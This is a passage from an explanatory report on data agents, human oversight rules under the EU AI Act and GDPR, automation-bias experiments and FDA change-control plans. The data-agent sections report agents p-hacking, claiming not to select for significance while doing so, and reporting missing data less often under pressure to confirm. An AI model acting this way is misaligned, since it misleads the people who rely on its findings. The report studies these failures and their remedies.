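International rules are further away. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement. Governments disagree over whether it should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Decisions at the talks require consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. Even a binding treaty might not apply to Maven if it covered only weapons that attack without a human order.

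## Data agents: AI systems that choose and run their own analyses

In the cases so far, people chose what the software should look for, such as flu, burglaries, overpaid benefits or military targets. Data agents, which use language models to analyse data, make more of these choices themselves, and some recent ones also choose which questions to ask. An agent that can easily run hundreds of analyses will find patterns in almost any data, including many that arose by chance.

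### From a request to a report

Suppose a manager at an online retailer asks a data agent why sales fell in March. The agent lists the tables in the company's database and reads a few rows of each. It then writes and runs a query that adds up sales by month. If the query fails because a column has an unexpected name, the agent corrects the query and tries again. It then splits sales by region, finds that most of the fall was in the north, and looks for a table that might explain why. The delivery records show many late parcels there in March, so the agent draws a chart and writes a report attributing the fall to the delays.

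*AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test for data agents, uses the same loop. The language model writes code, a separate program runs it in a closed-off environment, and the model reads the output before writing more. This lets the agent recover from mistakes, but it also makes each step depend on results the agent has already seen. The retailer's agent may have tried prices, advertising and the weather without the manager knowing before it found a match in the deliveries.

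### Six levels of autonomy

The six-step scale that Luo and colleagues use first appeared in *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The scale describes how work and responsibility pass from people to the agent.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Answers questions and suggests code | Run and check the suggestions |
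| L2 | Carries out procedures, using tools and correcting errors | Design the pipeline |
| L3 | Designs and runs the pipeline for a given goal | Supervise |
| L4 | Also decides what to investigate | Receive the results |
| L5 | Also invents new methods | Nothing |

At L3 a person still sets the goal, such as finding out why customers leave, but an L4 agent chooses for itself what to investigate. It might notice customers giving up monthly subscriptions for one-off purchases and start looking for the cause. People no longer supervise it because they assume it has become reliable enough to manage itself.

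Zhu and colleagues found no system that fully reaches L3. They place several just below it, at "Proto-L3", including Snowflake's Cortex, Google's BigQuery and research systems such as Data Interpreter and DeepAnalyze. These systems mostly combine operations that developers defined in advance, and DeepAnalyze has only five. They also tend to repair the step that just failed without reconsidering the whole approach, so they can get stuck repeating that step. Luo and colleagues describe L4 and L5 as speculative.

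The levels are based on who plans the analysis, not on what the agent may do with the result. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), data agents already adjust promotions and ban accounts they classify as fraudulent. An L2 agent with that authority could harm customers more than an L3 agent that can only write reports.

### Discovery agents

In *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (May 2026), IBM researchers Rossiello and Subramanian argue that many patterns in live data go unnoticed because no analyst thinks to ask about them. Their system takes the main step to L4 by proposing the questions itself, and new data can prompt it to propose new ones.

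Five agents work in sequence:

1. The first reads a description of the data, with summary statistics and sample records, and writes hypotheses. Each includes a question, a reason for asking it, an expected answer and a priority score.
2. The second turns a hypothesis into a plan and then into code. It writes one version for stored data and another for a live stream.
3. The third checks the code and sends faulty code back.
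4. The fourth chooses charts.
5. The fifth packages everything as a working application.

Every agent saves its output in a fixed format, so a user can trace any chart back to the code and hypothesis behind it. People can also review hypotheses before the system tests them, or read the code before the system uses it. The system therefore chooses its own questions, as at L4, while people can supervise it, as at L3. None of the six levels covers this combination.

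Rossiello and Subramanian evaluated the system through example uses in retail, finance and public data, without a benchmark. They give full details of one demonstration, on 74,880 events in New York City's parks. The system chose to test whether events followed a seasonal pattern, with the hypothesis that they would peak in spring and summer and be more frequent at weekends. Its analysis showed that events were concentrated in the warmer months and at weekends, and that most were free. Time stamps in the files show that it took about five minutes to go from describing the data to packaging the application.

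The demonstration shows that the steps work together and run quickly. It does not show that the system discovers anything an analyst would have missed, since it is unsurprising that parks are busier in summer. The application also used a stored file, so it did not test continuous discovery on a live stream. The checking agent marked the seasonal analysis "validated" although its record listed the runtime check, which tries the code on sample data, as "false". That check may have failed or never run, but either way "validated" meant only that the code was well formed, used available software and returned results in the right format. Rossiello and Subramanian list statistical validity among the problems still to solve.

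### What current agents get right

Agents do best when someone else has already designed the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code completed 93.4 percent of tasks correctly and OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1 percent. Counted by paper, the figures were 78.0 and 35.8 percent.

Choosing the right method is harder. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, each with a data set and a question but no method. The agent had to decide whether the data supported an effect and report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

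| Model | Right conclusion, easy tasks | Right conclusion, hard tasks | Right conclusion and close p-value, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The scores on hard tasks are poor, since tossing a coin would give the right conclusion half the time. In one cancer data set, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values that could distort a standard method, used the method anyway and reported an effect that was not there. Fisher-R1, a much smaller model that the team had trained specifically for such tests, chose a method less affected by extreme values. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and they would probably score higher.

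Business data cause different problems. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (September 2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about a simulated company. The models averaged 39.6 percent on questions that drew on several business systems, but 3.7 percent on questions that required a chain of linked look-ups. All nine had trouble adding up the time spent on sales calls. In *SynthCorp* (November 2026), a benchmark of 256 tasks, Anthropic's Opus beat DeepSeek and Gemma in every setting, and its lead was larger when the models could search in several steps.

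Some older scores mean little because the answer keys are unreliable. *Argo-Bench* cites an audit of two widely used database tests that found errors in 62.8 percent of the reference answers in Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8 percent in BIRD Mini-Dev. Correcting the BIRD answers moved some agents by up to nine places in the rankings.

### Eight true findings and fifty false ones

An agent can carry out every test correctly and still report mostly false findings. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its power. The expected numbers of findings are

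$$10 \times 0.80 = 8 \text{ true}, \qquad 990 \times 0.05 = 49.5 \text{ false}$$

About 86 percent of the reported findings are false. A human analyst who tested 1,000 hypotheses would have the same problem, and Google took a similar risk when it automatically chose among 50 million searches for Flu Trends. But an analyst would need months to do what an agent can do in hours, and usually has some reason to test one hypothesis before another.

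In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on anyone. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment and debt, each measured twice. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result 5 percent of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent.

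If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result about 60 percent of the time. GPT-6-Luna's higher rate suggests it also searched through subgroups or different versions of the analysis, which the instructions allowed.

The request may matter as much as the model. Gunsilius and colleagues also told agents to take the role of someone for or against immigration and analyse data on immigration and support for welfare. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to produce results that suited its assigned view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not, although GPT-6-Luna nearly always found something when asked for a compelling result. A manager who asks for "something interesting" could therefore cause the problem without wanting any particular answer.

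### Corrections, fresh data and logs

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. Another remedy is to retest every promising finding on data the agent has not seen. The table shows both remedies applied to the example above, assuming the tests are independent and the real effects are equally strong.

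| Procedure | True findings (of 10) | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 49.5 |
| Bonferroni correction | 1 | 0.05 |
| Second test on new data of the same size | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Existing data split in half, one test on each half | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Collecting new data is the best remedy here, but it takes time and money. Splitting the existing data takes less of both but leaves each half with less statistical power. The Bonferroni correction removes almost every false finding, along with most of the true ones. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, is often less strict, but it would yield hardly any more true findings in this example because real effects are so rare.

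Agents correct for multiple tests without being specifically told to. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not solve the problem, because the agent chooses which tests to count after seeing the data. If it looks at 200 comparisons but corrects only for the five it formally tested, the significance threshold is still far too lenient. An agent that searches a live stream also never reaches a final number of tests to correct for. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops methods that control the false discovery rate as a scientist or an agent adds one hypothesis after another.

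A log of every hypothesis at least records how many the agent tried. IBM's discovery system keeps one, but its design doesn't include a correction for multiple tests or held-out data. Its first agent also reads summary statistics and sample records before writing its hypotheses, so a logged hypothesis may already reflect a pattern in the data. The log can also undercount tests, because one entry may cover several. For example, one question about the New York parks was whether events marked "must see" differed in cost, location, time of day or type.

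Scientists often preregister a study, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this gives little protection when a language model does part of the analysis, because researchers can rerun a released model with different settings until they get the result they want. The paper proposes committing to a plan that uses the next model to be released, which nobody has yet been able to try.

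Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built safeguards into the agent itself. Their system, POPPER, tests one hypothesis in several ways. One agent designs the tests from descriptions of the tables without seeing the data, and another runs them. POPPER converts each p-value into a score, for example with

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

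and multiplies the scores. If there is no real effect, each score averages at most 1, and the product has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10, however many tests the agent runs. In one example, POPPER examined whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1 and a score of 0.5, and the second raised the product to 2.67. A third attempt produced no result. The fourth test took the product to about 31, enough to accept the hypothesis.

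The team shuffled data to remove any real effects and then ran POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. POPPER raised false alarms 8 to 10 percent of the time, in line with its 10 percent limit. It also confirmed about 64 percent of the published findings in DiscoveryBench, a benchmark for data-driven discovery. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false alarms reached 78 percent on one set of problems, so the limit holds only if the agent designs relevant tests and calculates valid p-values. POPPER controls errors for one hypothesis at a time, so an agent that gave it 990 false hypotheses could still get up to 99 false findings.

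Gunsilius and colleagues correct a finding after the agent has finished. They rerun the agent from the start on many smaller samples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let $a_1$ be that share among samples where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally, and $a_0$ the share among the rest. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

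If the results do not influence the agent's choice, $a_1$ equals $a_0$ and the p-value stays the same. If the original p-value is 0.01 and the agent repeats its choice on 20 percent of the favourable samples but 1 percent of the others, the corrected value is about 0.17, which is no longer significant.

The method cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 percent to about 5 percent, but it took 640 reruns per finding. It also misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. It detected an effect 49.5 percent of the time when such a test would have detected it 79 percent of the time. A company could reasonably do this many reruns before closing a factory, but probably not for every chart on a dashboard.

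### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer usually receives an agent's report and can often read the code behind it. Both may look sound even when the finding is false, because they leave out the analyses the agent tried and dropped. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to use only defensible methods. One agent had to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other had to find none. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. A reviewer who saw only one report would have had little reason to doubt it.

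Fa and Culjak propose that every claim come with a record of serious attempts to refute it, since an agent can run these as easily as the original analysis. But an agent could choose weak attempts, just as it can choose favorable results. Their suggestion that reviewers use their own agent to try to refute the claim is therefore safer.

An agent's own account of its analysis is not reliable. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected strongly for significant results while claiming not to. In the June test of reproducing published research, some tasks had missing data or code, and the agent should have reported this. Claude Code did so every time under normal instructions, but only 70 percent of the time when the instructions pushed it to confirm a result. Codex's rate fell from 90 to 60 percent. A reviewer can catch some faults by checking whether an agent's conclusions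 match its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), similar pressure barely changed Claude Code's estimates but reversed its verdict on the hypothesis.

Some of what the reviewer cannot see is private. Suppose a company asks an agent why staff are leaving, and the agent combines payroll, sick leave and office entry records. The report might say only that people often leave after a long illness, but to reach that conclusion the agent has assembled a medical and financial profile of each employee. In a small team, the conclusion itself may identify one person. *Agents That Know Too Much* explains that checking the final answer does not prevent such leaks, because sensitive information also passes through queries, intermediate tables and messages to other software. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may also reveal one user's data to another.

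Information-flow control is the only protection the survey compares that covers both leaks from combining data and leaks that build up across sessions. It labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and blocks labelled results from going where they are not allowed. In the example, any table built from sick-leave records would keep the records' restrictions, even if the reviewer never opened the table.

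### Limiting autonomy itself

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over. They rank systems by how much the language model decides, from a model that has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. They see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in systems at the highest level, and want developers to build agents that leave people some control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

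That example supports human control only where people have independent evidence to check, and the reviewer of an agent's report often has none. The proposed limit is also hard to apply to data agents because they routinely write and run code. How it applies to them depends almost entirely on what counts as a limit set in advance. Restricting what an agent can access and change may prevent more harm than restricting how it plans, since a highly autonomous agent that can only read park records may be safer than a simpler one that can ban customers.

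Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from how capable an agent is. Their five levels describe the user's role:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
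- An approver is asked only about risky steps or problems the agent cannot solve.
- An observer can watch and stop the agent, but does not otherwise take part.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit evidence about an agent to an independent body, which would certify the highest level of autonomy the agent may have with particular tools in a particular setting. A retailer's agent might be certified to analyse sales with the user as observer, but need approval before changing a price.

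Certificates could go out of date quickly, because developers often replace the underlying model and a new model may behave differently, as the immigration experiment shows. The independent body would need to test agents as fast as companies change them, or companies would have to keep using older versions. A certificate also cannot ensure that an approver reads what the agent submits. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, an approver who saw only the 58 significant results could not tell which eight were true. The certificate would also have to require the agent to show how many hypotheses it tested.

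## The EU AI Act and US medical device rules: human oversight and learning after approval

Independent certificates for data agents are only a proposal, but some laws already require a check before an AI system goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act requires one for uses it classes as high-risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before doctors can buy them. Lawmakers modelled both regimes on rules for products that stay the same after approval, and then had to adapt them to software that keeps changing. The AI Act also relies on people to catch errors that testing misses. Experiments suggest that people often fail to catch them, but do much better when the work is organised well.

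### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The full list also covers software that helps decide who receives public benefits or must repay them, so it would have included the Dutch childcare model. The company that develops a system (the provider) has most of the duties, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) has fewer.

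These duties would not apply to other systems that went wrong. Robodebt's averaging probably would not count as AI, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and dividing a salary by 26 involves no inference. Crime maps like PredPol's concern places, so they seem to fall outside both the high-risk list and the ban on individual crime prediction. The Act also exempts military systems such as Maven.

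### Article 14: understanding, overriding and stopping

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
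- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that brings it to a safe halt

The duty on interpretation would have helped the Dutch tax officials, who received risk scores without reasons. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of what makes oversight meaningful, but neither guarantees enough time. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. It does require oversight to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, and a regulator might one day interpret that requirement as limiting the pace of decisions.

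The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 9 percent of false matches get past both. But two people who look at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and in the worst case all 30 percent still get through. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

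The duty concerning automation bias is unusual for a product law because it names a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about it in a manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must clear each day. Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may prove little, with experiments, which measure whether oversight works but are expensive and depend on the setting.

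### Articles 15, 43 and 72: systems that keep learning

The Act's most direct rule on feedback loops is paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The rule would cover a bank's loan model that retrains on repayment records. Its provider would have to address the lack of repayment records for refused applicants.

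A lot depends on what "continue to learn" means. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the law's explanatory notes, describes it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that refits itself every night clearly qualifies. A model that engineers refit once a year and release as a new version may not, even though its data can contain the same loop. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 67* partly fills this gap. It calls for special attention to feedback loops in all training data, because they can gradually amplify existing discrimination. But recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

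"As far as possible" is also hard to enforce without an agreed measure. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify several legal shortcomings in this article of the Act.

Continuous learning also complicates approval. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Applied strictly, this rule could require a model that retrains every night to be reassessed each time. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, however, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

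For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out that assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore both decides which future changes to allow and judges whether its own plan is good enough. An authority can still investigate later.

How much a limit restrains change depends on which earlier version the provider compares each new version with. Suppose a lender's plan lets each monthly retraining raise or lower one group's refusal rate by up to one percentage point. A feedback loop that added a point every month would take the rate from 10 to 34 percent in two years without breaking the limit. If the plan compared every version with the one originally assessed, the second increase would exceed the limit. Article 43 does not specify which comparison to use.

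The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after it is sold and throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. That would matter in a hospital where one model's warnings change the records from which another model learns, as in the Mount Sinai simulation. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. Police have good reasons for secrecy, but a provider that cannot find out where officers went will struggle to tell whether patrols are distorting its data.

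### The 2026 postponement

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring, credit and benefits software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
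| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, so the standards would turn phrases like "as far as possible" into requirements an engineer can test. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

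The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to when such support was ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. If it publishes on that date, providers of stand-alone systems would have three months to use the guidance.

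The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 or the bans already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, describes the law's main provisions and risk-based approach as intact. However, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission can also limit the Act's application to medical devices where device law already contains similar requirements for AI.

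Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the amendment gave the EU more time without reducing the burden. Deman (2026), in the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, finds the Act too weak in some respects. Deman argues that the Act is poorly suited to addressing discrimination in the legal sense because it treats bias as a technical defect in a product, and that it leaves a gap for bias that emerges only once a system is in use.

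Both complaints can be true, because a vague duty can be expensive for a company that tries to comply and nearly useless to a person who wants to prove a breach. Clear standards would help with both problems, and the postponement is worthwhile only if the standards bodies use the time to finish them.

### The right to a human decision

An older European right applies whether or not software counts as AI. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Automated processing includes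 simple arithmetic, so Article 22 could apply to a European scheme like Robodebt, though a government might pass a law to authorise it.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

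The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a company must explain in an understandable way how it actually used a person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

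Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

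A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so a person who is merely on the loop would not meet the test.

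Spot checks do not meet the requirement either, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This rule is right for protecting an individual, but organisations should still sample decisions. A week of random checks would have exposed Robodebt's method, whereas reviewing one file at a time can correct each case without anyone noticing the pattern.

Few British organisations say they make fully automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 1 percent of businesses, and 10 percent of large ones, reported doing so in 2024. The ICO suspects that many others call their systems "decision support" because a person is involved somewhere. Among organisations that use AI, 84 percent say they check its outputs and 67 percent report significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the checks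 find.

In September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee examined this reliance on checking. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers with enough information and independence to reach a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must be able to act on that view in the time available.

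The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The UK government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Whether people catch the machine's errors

All these laws depend on a properly placed person noticing when a machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, used existing research to test whether people can do this. Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably do what many of the policies require. The policies may also cause harm by making a faulty system look safe. Green proposed requiring agencies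 to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and allowing the public to review that evidence.

Later experiments mostly support Green's conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans but wrong for twelve of the next forty.

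| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A product that was wrong on 30 percent of scans would not stay in use for long, so errors would be rarer in practice, and reviewers would probably find it harder to stay alert for them.

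Article 14 relies partly on explanations and awareness, but neither helped much in two other medical experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what had influenced the model. The images showed that the model was using irrelevant features, but the clinicians who saw them were not significantly more accurate.

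Training in the use of AI did not prevent the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice on every case scored 84.9 percent, while those who received wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73.3 percent.

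The European Commission's research centre directly tested whether human oversight protects against discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Each recommendation may have looked reasonable by itself, a problem the Dutch tax officials also faced.

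People do not necessarily trust machines more than they trust other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which suggests that distrusting computers would not be enough to correct it.

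### When oversight works

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding correct outputs. Let $e$ be the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $o$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of wrong decisions after review is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose a good reviewer corrects 80 percent of a machine's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time, review cuts the error rate to 8 percent. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, review raises the error rate slightly, to 5.75 percent. As machines improve, reviewers need to be more selective about which outputs they change to reduce the error rate. This calculation treats all errors alike, though, and review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones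 it adds.

The same pattern appears in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people alone outperformed the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better.

A good real example of people catching errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores calls to a child protection hotline and staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the model show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. Staff did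 not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not come from the model.

The order of work can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing its answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, so an employer who chooses a design based on staff preference may well choose a less safe one.

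A regulator could use these methods to test oversight directly. A deployer could mix cases with known wrong outputs into the ordinary work, as long as nobody acted on those outputs, and record how many the reviewers caught and how many correct outputs they changed. Article 14 does not require such a test, but it would show whether reviewers had enough time and information without the law having to set a review time.

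### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

For software that changes, the FDA relies more on agreeing in advance how it may change than on having someone watch each output. Normally a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages retraining, because each improvement could mean months of waiting. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission.

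The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set beforehand, and release the update. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

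In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated an early version of the idea with software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Suppose its maker wants to reduce false alarms. The description would list one change, retraining on records from more hospitals, and state that the software's purpose and inputs will stay the same.

The protocol would require test patients whom the model has never seen. It might also demand fewer false alarms than before and a sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that trigger an alarm, that is above 90 percent even after allowing for chance. If the new version catches 93 percent of 400 emergencies, the lower end of the usual 95 percent margin is

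$$0.93 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{400}} \approx 0.905$$

and the version passes. The same 93 percent measured on 100 emergencies would have a lower end of about 0.88, and the maker could not release it under the plan. The impact assessment might note that fewer false alarms make nurses more likely to respond to real ones. It might also note that a better average could hide worse results for older patients, and point to a separate pass mark for that group.

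If every test succeeds, the maker records the results, updates the software and informs users. To claim that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker needs a new FDA review, because that claim would go beyond the purpose the agency authorised.

The plan would still need to address the kind of feedback seen in the Mount Sinai simulation. When a nurse responds to an alarm and stabilises the patient, the records may make the alarm look false, and retraining on them would teach the model not to raise an alarm in such cases. Testing on new records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same mistake. The protocol would have to specify how experts should classify patients treated after an alarm, and the FDA's reviewers would have to notice if this was missing.

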